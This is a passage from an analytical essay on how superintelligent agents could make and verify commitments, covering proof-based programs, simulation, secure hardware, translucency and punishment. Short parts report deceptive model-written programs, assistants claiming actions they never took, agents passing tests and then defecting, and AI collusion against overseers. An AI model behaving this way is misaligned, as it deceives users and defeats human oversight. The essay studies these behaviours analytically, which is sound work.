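6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that A and B both cooperate.
7. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the infinite regress by using a single sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues explain it with the sentence S, "If S is provable, then both programs cooperate." Suppose S is provable. The proof system can then also prove that S is provable, and by combining this with S it can prove that both programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate. This is S itself, so S has now been proved, and both programs cooperate.

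The same argument can't show that two FairBots defect, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Critch and colleagues also study CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), or *CupodBot*, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect on each other, because the same reasoning now makes defection self-fulfilling. This happens even though CupodBot seems friendlier than FairBot, since it cooperates by default.

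### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined so far can't be written as a program, because no program can always determine whether a statement has a proof. Critch and colleagues therefore analyse a version that checks only proofs of up to k characters, usually called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). They prove that two copies cooperate if k is large enough.

The limit on proof length, k, matters even in easy cases. If k is 10, CupodBot cannot prove that a program whose only instruction is to defect will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. If k is a billion, or around 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

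Searching every possible string in alphabetical order would take far too long, because the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the theorem holds for any search order, and Critch and colleagues observe that if both programs try the right proof first, they will finish in a tiny fraction of a second. So an agent that wanted cooperation could send a suitable proof along with its code, and the other would only have to check it. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots with a better search method could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer, but they leave the problem open.

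They also study a program that comes closer to the promise in Alexander's story. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. Löb's theorem applies again, so two of these programs cooperate with each other, though they might be expected to wait for each other forever. They also cooperate with DupocBot.

Human institutions might be able to do something similar. Critch and colleagues imagine two organisations that inspect each other's rules, staff and culture, and then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Each has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. The statement is circular and nobody enforces it, but it comes true because both sides read it and act on their policies.

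The main weakness of this approach is that each agent must be able to prove that the other will cooperate. If a program's code is too complicated to analyse, DupocBot defects, even if the program would have cooperated. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

### Cooperating after a simulation

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2019) fixes the approach of simply running the opponent's program. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the result.

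Suppose A and B both use this program with ε = 0.1. One possible run goes as follows:

```
A draws a random number (not in the lucky 10%), so it simulates B
   simulated B draws (not in the lucky 10%), so it simulates A
      simulated A draws (in the lucky 10%), so it cooperates
   simulated B copies that and cooperates
A copies that and cooperates
```

B chooses its actual move by running a separate chain. Every chain eventually ends, because each program in it has a 10 per cent chance of stopping. The average chain contains nine simulations, and only about one in 200 contains 50 or more. The last program in each chain always cooperates and the others all copy it, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

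This leaves the simulator slightly worse off against a program that always defects. The simulator still cooperates 10 per cent of the time, so it averages 0.9 and the defector averages 1.4. The defector would have got 3 by cooperating, so it gains nothing by defecting.

A larger ε would make defecting worthwhile. A program that always defects gets 1 + 4ε on average, which is more than 3 when ε is above one half. A program that defects at random with a tiny probability p is harder to deter. It gains about 2p from defecting on a cooperator and loses about 3(1 − ε)p because the simulation sometimes shows it defecting. The loss is at least as large as the gain only if ε is at most one third.

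If a program receives exactly the same kind of input in a simulation as in the real game, it can't tell which one it is in, so it can't cheat by cooperating in simulations and defecting in the real game.

Simulation is easy to implement and works even when nobody can understand the opponent's code. But with three or more players, the number of simulations can grow without limit. For example, if each program simulates both of the others nine times out of ten, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average.

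It is not always enough for a program to simulate one randomly chosen opponent, as an example from Cooper and colleagues shows. Players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 points or take 8 for themselves, and player 1 can move 3 points from one of them to the other as a punishment. If all three cooperate, each gets 6. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect. Player 2 might be cheating, or it might be punishing player 3 for cheating, so player 1 doesn't know whom to punish.

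Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which fixes how many layers of simulation remain. Their programs can then support any achievable payoffs that give every player more than its minimax payoff. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulation cannot produce everything that Tennenholtz's copy-matching can.

### Do different cooperators recognise each other?

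A promise to cooperate with everyone who has promised the same is not very useful if it works only between agents that chose the same method. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that the proof-based programs and the simulator all cooperate with one another. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of them.

FairBot cooperates with the simulator if it can prove that the simulator cooperates, and the simulator then copies FairBot and cooperates too. So if the simulator's cooperation is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a proof of that implication yields a proof that the simulator cooperates, so both agents cooperate. For this purpose, "the same promise" can mean the same way of responding to others, even when the code and the method are completely different.

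However, some programs designed to cooperate do not reach mutual cooperation. Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a particular proof system.

Their argument uses the fact that CupodBot is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. The proof system numbers the two moves 0 and 1, but no axiom specifies which is which. Swapping the moves therefore turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so either both programs find the proof they are looking for or neither does. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. So both searches fail, whatever the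 limit on proof length, and each program makes its default move. CupodBot cooperates and gets 0, while DupocBot defects and gets 5.

CupodBot cooperates here only because its search for a proof of defection fails, and DupocBot cannot prove within its own limit that the search will fail. DupocBot's code has no instruction to exploit anyone, but it exploits CupodBot because it treats cooperation it can't verify as defection. An agent joining a pact of conditional cooperators would do better to require proof of cooperation than to cooperate by default, which risks mutual defection with agents like itself and exploitation by agents that require proof.

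### PrudentBot and the promise to literally everyone

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. CooperateBot would cooperate whatever FairBot did, so FairBot gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting.

They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects on DefectBot, a program that always defects. FairBot meets both conditions, but CooperateBot fails the second, so PrudentBot defects on it.

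PrudentBot needs the second test because FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with it, so it can tell them apart only by how they act toward another program. Barasz and colleagues prove that a proof-based program that checks only how its opponent acts toward it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect on CooperateBot.

The second test also needs a stronger proof system. FairBot defects on DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that arithmetic is free of contradictions, since a contradictory system can prove anything. If arithmetic is free of contradictions, it cannot prove that it is, so PrudentBot adds this assumption as an extra axiom. Limits on proof length make the test harder still. Duclaux and colleagues note that a proof that a search has failed may be longer than the limit on the search.

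The next table shows what each program does when it meets different opponents. "Other conditional cooperators" means FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulator.

| | A copy of itself | Other conditional cooperators | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| **FairBot** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| **PrudentBot** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
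| **Simulator** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates with probability ε |

The simulator sometimes cooperates even with DefectBot, so Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires only that the opponent defect on DefectBot with at least some chosen probability. If ε is 0.1, the simulator defects on DefectBot 90 per cent of the time. PrudentBot and the simulator therefore cooperate if the chosen probability is 90 per cent or less, but PrudentBot defects if it is 95 per cent.

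A promise to cooperate with everyone therefore earns 3 against FairBot and 0 against PrudentBot. A slightly narrower promise would earn 3 against both. An agent that provably cooperated with everyone except DefectBot would pass PrudentBot's tests, although stricter programs might also require evidence that it defects against other defectors.

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to defend exploiting CooperateBot, an agent that always cooperates. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate into something much nastier, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates by not mutating, and nobody feels obliged to repay it by spreading it. The example shows that unconditional cooperation does not by itself create an obligation. It is less convincing for a superintelligence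 that has chosen to cooperate with everyone, because other agents might care how it is treated.

PrudentBot might do badly if other programs penalized it for defecting against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that for any two proof-based programs that ever behave differently, a third exists that cooperates with one and defects against the other, so no program is best against every opponent. For example, a program could cooperate only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot would get 3 against it by cooperating, while PrudentBot would get at most 1. Barasz and colleagues doubt that such oddly specific programs would arise naturally, but an agent that wanted to protect unconditional cooperators could write one on purpose.

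Unconditional cooperators can also survive alongside conditional ones. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, in which programs that scored above average became more common. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for its victim. Every starting population they sampled ended in full cooperation. In some runs only DupocBot survived, but in most it shared the population with CooperateBot and a version of tit for tat. All three cooperate with each other and score the same, so selection doesn't eliminate CooperateBot.

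DefectBot could still invade a population of only CooperateBots. In every fully cooperative equilibrium of the eight programs, each player chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. PrudentBot, which was not among the eight, would have scored 3 against CooperateBot, while the survivors scored 2.

### Language models as players

Barasz and colleagues caution that their theorems do not show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. The programs exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the calculations could be too long to carry out. Language models can be used to test the idea more roughly, because they can write programs and read those written by others without proving anything.

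In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well leading models could predict and classify what programs would do in such games. They also had model-based agents submit programs over repeated rounds, both in pairs and in an evolutionary setting where strategies competed. Some programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive. Deceptive code is a bigger danger here than in the theory, because FairBot accepts only a valid proof, whereas a language model judges what the code will do and can be wrong.

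Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had a language model read an opponent's code, write a program in response, and improve it using game scores and software tests. They report success in several coordination games and in a grid world where agents gather food together. These tasks mostly test whether agents can find a good joint plan. Agents have much less incentive to betray a partner in them than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the results provide little evidence about whether a conditional promise would hold.

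Temptation matters more in CT-Bench, a board game for studying promises and contracts between language models. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) has two copies of the same model play it on a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares. Players must hand in a chip of the matching colour to enter a square, but one starts with 14 red chips and two green, and the other with 14 blue and two green. Players who reach the goal score 20 points plus 5 for each chip they have left, and those who don't reach it score nothing.

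The researchers tested six models on 80 boards. Both players could reach the goal alone on 20 boards, each needed chips from the other on another 20, and only one player needed help on the remaining 40.

In the main version of the game, players could promise to pay for each other's future moves, but nothing forced them to keep their word. On average, players failed to make 32 per cent of the promised payments when they fell due. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. A player could also miss a payment because it had run out of chips, so not every failure was a betrayal.

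The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game began. In the most successful type of contract, the players agreed which squares each would pay for, a separate model turned the agreement into structured data, and the game made the payments automatically. A player that could not pay scored zero. Average joint scores rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 79 per cent of the time, up from 61 per cent without a contract.

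Contracts left in ordinary language did worse than no contract on those boards, with both players finishing only 46 per cent of the time. Under these contracts, a judge model reread the negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered a move. The players promised to cover about as many squares as in the automatic contracts, so the terms were not obviously worse. But those promises were usually not quite enough to reach the goal, and the players then made fewer of the extra trades they needed. When they turned down a trade, they gave the existing contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under automatic contracts.

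Where only one player needed help, automatic contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The stronger player could have asked for something in return for its help, but the models often agreed that each would cover the same number of squares. A third type of contract, which let players promise each other points for reaching the goal, led to much more one-sided deals. On 39 per cent of the boards where one player was stronger, only one player stood to receive points from the other.

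The six models tested in CT-Bench all date from 2025. Each played only against itself, and most played each board only once under each type of contract. The game also enforced the contracts, whereas two superintelligences might have no outside enforcer. CT-Bench is therefore better evidence that language models can negotiate useful commitments than that they could make those commitments binding on their own.

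## How could one agent verify another's commitment?

In a program game, each player receives the other's real source code. Two superintelligences that met in space would have no such guarantee. Each would see only what the other chose to show it and what it could find out for itself. Before relying on a promise, an agent would need to know four things:

1. The code it has seen is the code the other agent is running.
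2. That code does what the other agent claims.
3. The other agent will not replace the code later.
4. No hidden copy, ally or successor of the other agent will act differently.

A gap in any of these is enough to undermine the promise. For example, a flawless proof that a program cooperates is useless if a different program controls the weapons.

### Is this the code that runs?

The most developed kind of evidence comes from secure hardware. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. It uses a secret key to sign a statement of which code it has loaded, and others can check the signature remotely. Schlegel and Sun report that running language models this way slows Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7 per cent, so speed isn't much of an obstacle.

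Security is a bigger problem. Attackers have recovered secrets by timing a processor's memory cache, by watching which parts of memory a program uses, and by exploiting instructions that the processor runs early in case it needs them. An owner who recovered the signing key could forge a statement about any code.

Even if the hardware is perfect, an agent has to trust whoever made it. People who rely on these signatures trust the chip's manufacturer, but superintelligences from different stars would have no supplier in common. If one of them provided the chip, the other would have to worry about a back door.

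They could instead build a machine together, with each side watching every step, and then hand their resources over to it. Neither would need to verify the other's code, because the original agents would no longer control anything. This is also a way to carry out the merger of values that Alexander describes. It could fail if the stronger agent hid a flaw in the design that the weaker one could not spot. The handover is risky too, since whoever transfers its resources first could lose them all. They could reduce that risk by taking turns to hand over 1 per cent at a time, so that neither could cheat the other out of more than 1 per cent.

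### Does the code do what the agent claims?

No general test can determine whether any given agent will keep its commitment. Rice's theorem (1953) states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will cooperate. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, defects if the checker predicts cooperation, and cooperates if it predicts defection. The checker would be wrong about that program.

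Real agents have to act by some deadline, so a verifier with enough computing power could run the other agent's code to see what it does. But a program can still defeat the check if it has time to run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A weaker superintelligence might therefore be unable to predict a stronger one even with the stronger one's complete code, while the stronger one could easily predict the weaker.

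Duclaux and colleagues give a version for proofs of limited length. Their AntiBot plays against a copy of itself and searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that the copy will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the copy would find it too and cooperate, making the conclusion false, so a proof system that proves only true statements can't contain one. AntiBot therefore defects, but no proof of this fits within k characters.

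Rice's theorem is less of a problem than it sounds, because a verifier only needs to understand the program in front of it, not every possible program. A program whose only instruction is to cooperate, for example, is easy to verify. A verifier can trust only the programs it can prove will keep their commitments, and an agent that wants to be trusted can make its own program easy to verify. The proof-based cooperators in the last section work like this.

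But an honest agent can fail the test if it is written awkwardly. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. It looks for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, and cooperates if it doesn't find one. It would cooperate with DupocBot, but to verify this, DupocBot would have to prove that the program's search will fail, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. If none does, DupocBot defects. The program could probably have avoided this problem by comparing its opponent's text directly with CupodBot's.

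A superintelligence may be too complicated for another agent to check as a whole. It could still hand one narrow decision, such as whether to fire on another civilisation, to a small program that others can check. The program gives the same orders whoever runs it, so both sides can work them out separately. The other side must still establish that the superintelligence will obey, which is easier if the program physically controls the weapons than if it only gives advice.

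If nobody can analyse the code, the verifier can test it, but testing has limits. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other player observes, the possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, leaving aside randomised choices of program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect. An agent that can tell a test from a real encounter can pass every test and then defect, and it would be hard to build a test that convincingly fakes a meeting between two interstellar civilisations.

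### Promises an agent is unable to keep

An agent may also promise something it has no means of doing, even if it is sincere or at least has no plan to cheat. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, study AI assistants that promise to act after their current turn in a conversation. For example, an assistant might say it will send a reminder tomorrow when nothing in its software will make it run again until the user writes.

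The researchers gave 293 requests of this sort to four fairly small models that anyone can download. When the models had no tools and no information about their own situation, 45.9 per cent of their replies failed: 37.2 per cent made a promise the model couldn't keep, and 8.7 per cent claimed it had done something it hadn't. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent, but the researchers also used it to judge the replies, including its own. It tended to mark replies as failures when human annotators did not. After correcting for this, the failure rate for the smaller models is still at least 31.5 per cent.

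A scheduling tool reduced the smaller models' failures to 14.8 per cent, but they still sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. Telling the models when they would and wouldn't run reduced failures without tools from 45.9 to 25.0 per cent, but made no difference with the scheduler.

The assistants made these promises to users and had nothing to gain by breaking them, so the results are not evidence about betrayal. But Tang and colleagues can spot an empty promise as soon as an assistant makes it, by comparing what it promised with what its tools allow. A superintelligence could check a rival's threats and promises the same way. A rival that vows to avenge its own destruction, for instance, needs weapons that would survive that destruction.

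### Replacements, copies and successors

A proof about an agent's current code applies to its future behavior only if that code controls what replaces it. The agent could commit to refusing all changes, but it would then be stuck with its original design, including any bugs. It could instead accept only successors that keep its promises, but it would have to check that they do.

Löb's theorem limits checking by proof. The successor will act on its own proofs, so the agent wants to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the agent would have to prove that the system proves only true statements, and Löb's theorem rules this out for any consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic. One way to avoid this is to require something simpler, such as that every successor contain the same small program with the same control over the weapons.

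Hardware might also be designed to load only the approved code, but an owner who can build new hardware can get around this restriction. An updateless agent would not want to, but the verifier would first have to check that the agent was updateless.

Hidden copies are harder to deal with because the verifier has to show that none exist. Tang and colleagues draw on the standard principle that an agent cannot commit someone else just by promising on their behalf. If a chatbot says a colleague will call back, nobody is committed to calling unless the chatbot can assign the task. Likewise, a superintelligence's promise doesn't bind an ally that never agreed to it.

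Instead of inspecting code, the verifier could look for the resources an agent's hidden copies would use, since any copy needs matter and energy and gives off heat. The verifier only needs to rule out copies strong enough to change the outcome, but small copies can grow. A hidden probe that doubled in size every year would be about a million times larger after twenty years. The parties might therefore agree to hold each agent responsible for its copies and successors, which would give it a reason to control them. This agreement would achieve little if the copies could win before anyone responded.

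### When the power to simulate helps and when it harms

Verification takes resources, and the amount it takes affects how honest the other side will be. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. The simulated player either doesn't know about the simulation or can't react to it.

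In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI from a company named Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice expects to lose her savings, so she declines.

Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first. The game gains a new equilibrium, in which she simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly, and Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. Neither can do better:

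- If Alice trusts blindly, she expects 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250.
- If she simulates, she avoids the loss but pays the fee, and expects 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250.
- If Bobble cooperates, it gets $25,000. If it defects, it gets $150,000 one time in six, which is also $25,000 on average.

Both do better than if Alice had walked away, but Bobble still defects sometimes. If Bobble never defected, Alice would stop paying to check, and Bobble would then start defecting. A cheaper simulation makes Bobble defect less often without making Alice check more often. At $1,000, Bobble defects only 1 per cent of the time and Alice still checks five times in six. If the fee is above $20,000, this kind of cooperation is no longer worth it to her. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks away because Bobble will almost certainly defect, exists at any positive price.

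Kovařík and colleagues prove that when distrust of one player is the only obstacle to cooperation, letting the other player simulate them makes possible an outcome that is better for both, provided the simulation takes few enough resources. In other games, simulation can harm either player or both.

The ability to simulate another agent can leave both worse off. For example, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second keeps the money in an account with a four-letter password, and the first can try to guess it and steal everything. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to prison, so the first person doesn't try. But if he can easily simulate his partner, he learns the password. The partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both get nothing.

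Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it, even if it is free. In the next game, the first number in each cell is the simulator's payoff.

| | Other plays left | Other plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better by playing left whatever the simulator does, so the simulator plays down. The simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1. If the simulator simulates the other player first, the other player can play right, knowing that the simulator will see this and play up to get 1 instead of 0. The other player then gets 2. The simulator's ability to simulate therefore lets the other player commit to playing right. If simulating doesn't reduce the simulator's payoff, the original outcome is still an equilibrium, but a small chance of mistakes can stop it from being one.

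An agent that wants to verify promises may therefore want to limit what it can see. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which players can benefit from simulation only if the simulating player must give up some payoff to do it, but not too much. They also show that working out whether simulation would help is computationally hard for games in general.

### Disclosure in exchange for disclosure

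The partner in the password example would willingly have revealed her intentions if she could have kept the password secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) use a war example to study the same problem in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*.

Country 1 offers to split a territory with country 2 but doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Suppose a weak army would win a war 30 per cent of the time and a strong one 70 per cent, the territory is worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A weak country 2 will accept any share above 0.2, and a strong one any share above 0.6. Country 1 gets about 0.8 if a low offer is accepted, 0.2 if it leads to war, and 0.4 from a high offer that either type would accept. It does better with the low offer unless it thinks a strong army is at least two-thirds likely. If it makes the low offer and the army is strong, the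 countries fight and lose a combined 0.2.

If country 2 has a strong army, it could prove this to country 1 by inviting inspectors. But the inspectors would also discover which of two places in its defences is weak. Country 1 wouldn't risk a sneak attack on a guess, because it would lose more by choosing the wrong place than it would gain by choosing the right one. After an inspection, it would know where to attack. Country 2 may therefore keep its strength secret and fight a war that both sides would like to avoid.

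DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Country 2 submits a device that will reveal everything to country 1 only if country 1's device is committed to the agreed split and will not exploit what it learns. They prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it and withheld their own information, including every such outcome that wastes no possible gains.

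The devices in the proof recognise each other by identity, as CliqueBot does. DiGiovanni and Clifton also extend Oesterheld's simulator to give a version that judges other programs by what they do. Like the simulator, this version is slightly exploitable, because it discloses or cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.01, a player can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game by submitting a different program, but with ε = 0.1 the limit is about 23 per cent.

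An agent that shows its code may also reveal private information stored there. To avoid this, it could keep the information in a separate module, or both agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies can read each other completely but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the devices decided, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything else. Schlegel and Sun propose a similar use of secure hardware, in which an agent examines information and then provably forgets it if there is no deal.

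These methods require both sides to trust the box, and DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent must still show that the code it shared governs its behaviour. They add that separately trained neural networks may not be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. Superintelligences from different stars would not have had developers who coordinated, though they might be much better at reading unfamiliar code.

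### How reliable does recognition have to be?

Some doubt will probably remain after any inspection. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier worked out how much doubt a conditional cooperator can tolerate. He called agents "translucent" if others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

Suppose a share r of the population are conditional cooperators and the rest are defectors. Two conditional cooperators recognise each other with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A defector fools a conditional cooperator with probability q. With the usual payoffs, everyone gets at least 1 except when a defector fools them:

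- A conditional cooperator gains 2 when it recognises another and loses 1 when a defector fools it, so it expects 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q.
- A defector gains 4 when it fools someone, so it expects 1 + 4rq.

Being a conditional cooperator pays better when

2rp − (1 − r)q > 4rq, that is, when p/q > (3r + 1)/(2r).

If half the population are conditional cooperators, they must recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as a defector fools them. The ratio must be above 6.5 if only a tenth are conditional cooperators, and above 2 even if almost all are.

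Suppose p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. If half the population are conditional cooperators (r = 0.5), a conditional cooperator expects a payoff of 1.7 and a defector 1.4. If only a tenth are (r = 0.1), the payoffs are 0.98 and 1.08, so defecting is better. At this level of accuracy, conditional cooperation beats defection only when more than a fifth of the population practice it, so the first superintelligences to adopt it would need much better methods of verification than later ones.

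The required ratio also rises with the temptation to defect. If a lone defector got 21 instead of 5, the ratio would have to exceed 10.5 with r = 0.5. It would have to be far higher if betrayal won an entire galaxy.

An agent can improve its ratio by being stricter, at a cost. Suppose a genuine cooperator passes a test 90 per cent of the time and a defector 50 per cent, and results on different tests are independent. With r = 0.5, the average payoffs are:

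| Tests to pass | p | q | p/q | Conditional cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| **2** | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.6 | 1.53 | 1.50 |
| **3** | 0.53 | 0.13 | 4.3 | 1.47 | 1.25 |

Conditional cooperators get slightly less with each extra test because they fail to recognise each other more often. But defectors lose more, so conditional cooperation becomes worthwhile. This assumes that the tests are independent, which is generous, since a defector that learns to pass one test may have learned to pass them all.

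Critics of Gauthier object that faking the disposition would be even better than having it. An agent that everyone takes for a conditional cooperator gets 3 from other cooperators by cooperating and 5 by cheating. The formula supports this objection if faking is easy. With a perfect fake, q equals p, so their ratio is 1, which is below the threshold of 2, and the genuine disposition never does better.

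One reply is that successful fakes would make others stop believing the signs, which limits what fakers can gain but doesn't make sincerity the better choice. A better reply is that faking can be difficult. With p and q both 0.8 and r = 0.5, a faker expects 2.6 and a sincere agent 1.4, so faking stops being worthwhile if the effort reduces the faker's payoff by more than 1.2. For humans, the difficulty may come from having to control their expressions and remember their lies. Software that shows its code would have to hide a second set of instructions from an expert reader, or run different code from what it shows. Being sincere could then be the easiest way to look sincere. The strength of this reply depends on how well the verifier can establish which code is running.

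In a related game-theoretic model, players are translucent, meaning that a player who privately decides to deviate may give the plan away. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) describes this as free but unreliable simulation and cites Capraro and Halpern's result that it can increase cooperation. With the payoffs used here, a player who plans to defect on a cooperator gets 1 if the other notices in time and 5 otherwise, so planning to defect is worse than cooperating if the chance of discovery is above one half.

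Duclaux and colleagues tested partial transparency with the eight programs from their population simulations. Each program received probabilities for which of the eight it was facing, instead of the opponent's code. It cooperated if the probability that its opponent was one it would cooperate with was at least some threshold, which they call its caution. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent that the probabilities removed.

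Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At a caution of 0.8, with signals based on how programs behave, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, full cooperation required a transparency of only 0.14, or 0.07 with signals based on how similar the programs' code looked. At a caution of 1, it required complete transparency.

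These thresholds depend on an assumption about the length of certain proofs that nobody has proved or disproved. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but not through a single threshold. The programs also only had to tell apart eight possible opponents, all from a known list, so the figures can't be applied to superintelligences. Duclaux and colleagues were mainly worried about AI systems colluding against their human overseers, and to prevent that, people might want less transparency between the systems.

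### Long delays and agents that can only model each other

Two superintelligences a thousand light years apart would always have old information about each other. If A asks B's hardware to sign a statement about its code, the answer arrives two thousand years later and describes B as it was a thousand years before it arrived. A mathematical proof about the code is still valid on arrival, but the message can't show that B hasn't since replaced the code or built an ally. A could send inspectors to live near B. Their reports would be just as late, but they could respond to a breach immediately if A trusted them with that power.

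Delay also makes cheating more profitable. If A answers a breach by defecting forever, as in the endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, B feels the effect only after two thousand years. For cooperation to be at least as good for B, it must care about what happens two thousand years from now at least half as much as about the present, which means discounting the future by no more than about 0.035 per cent a year. An agent with plans for billions of years might easily be that patient, but one that expected to win outright within two thousand years would not expect any later losses.

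If the agents can't exchange signals at all, each can only estimate what kinds of agents exist and what they would do. Suppose A thinks the other is a conditional cooperator with probability x and otherwise a defector. The conditional cooperator predicts A's choice correctly with probability a, and does whatever it predicts A will do. A then expects 3xa from cooperating and 1 + 4x(1 − a) from defecting, so it should cooperate if

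a > (1 + 4x)/(7x).

If A is certain that the other agent is a conditional cooperator, that agent's predictions must be right more than 71 per cent of the time. If A thinks the chance of that is one half, the predictions must be right more than 86 per cent of the time. If A thinks the chance is one third or less, even perfect predictions aren't enough.

An agent that sends no signals can't forge any, but others might still predict its behavior incorrectly. Verification is harder for the weaker agent, which may lack the computing power to simulate the stronger one. It might instead be able to model the stronger agent as it was in the distant past, when it was small and simple. If that early version adopted a simple rule meant to bind all its successors, the weaker agent could work out what the rule requires today, but it would still have to guess whether the successors obey it.

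## Does punishing those who refuse make cooperation stable?

An agent that cannot check a promise beforehand may learn that the promise was false only after cooperating with an agent that defected. If the two never meet again, a conditional cooperator has no way to respond, but a punisher can still retaliate, and the prospect of punishment might persuade the other side to keep its promise.

Suppose an agent expects everyone it meets to cooperate. It gets 5 by defecting instead of 3, a gain of 2. Suppose also that a punisher who has seen a defection can pay 1 to make the defector lose 4. If a share s of agents are punishers, a defector expects to lose 4s, so defecting is worse than cooperating when

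4s > 2, that is, when s > 1/2.

A defector averages 3.4 if 40 per cent of agents punish, which is more than it would get by cooperating, but 2.6 if 60 per cent do, which is less. Harsher punishment lowers the share of punishers needed to deter defection. If each punisher could inflict a loss of 20, just over one in ten would be enough.

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* points out another advantage of punishment in groups, which is that it can target a free rider alone. Cooperators who instead respond by withdrawing their cooperation also lose what they were gaining from each other.

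However, the target may retaliate. Wolff's *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* models a population in which a tendency to retaliate against punishers can evolve. Punishment can still increase cooperation, but it cannot stabilise full cooperation if mutations keep introducing other strategies. A weak superintelligence that punished a much stronger one would probably lose far more than 1.

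Even when the punisher loses little by punishing, it gains nothing in return. It has already received 0 from the failed cooperation, and punishing reduces this to −1.

### The chain-store game

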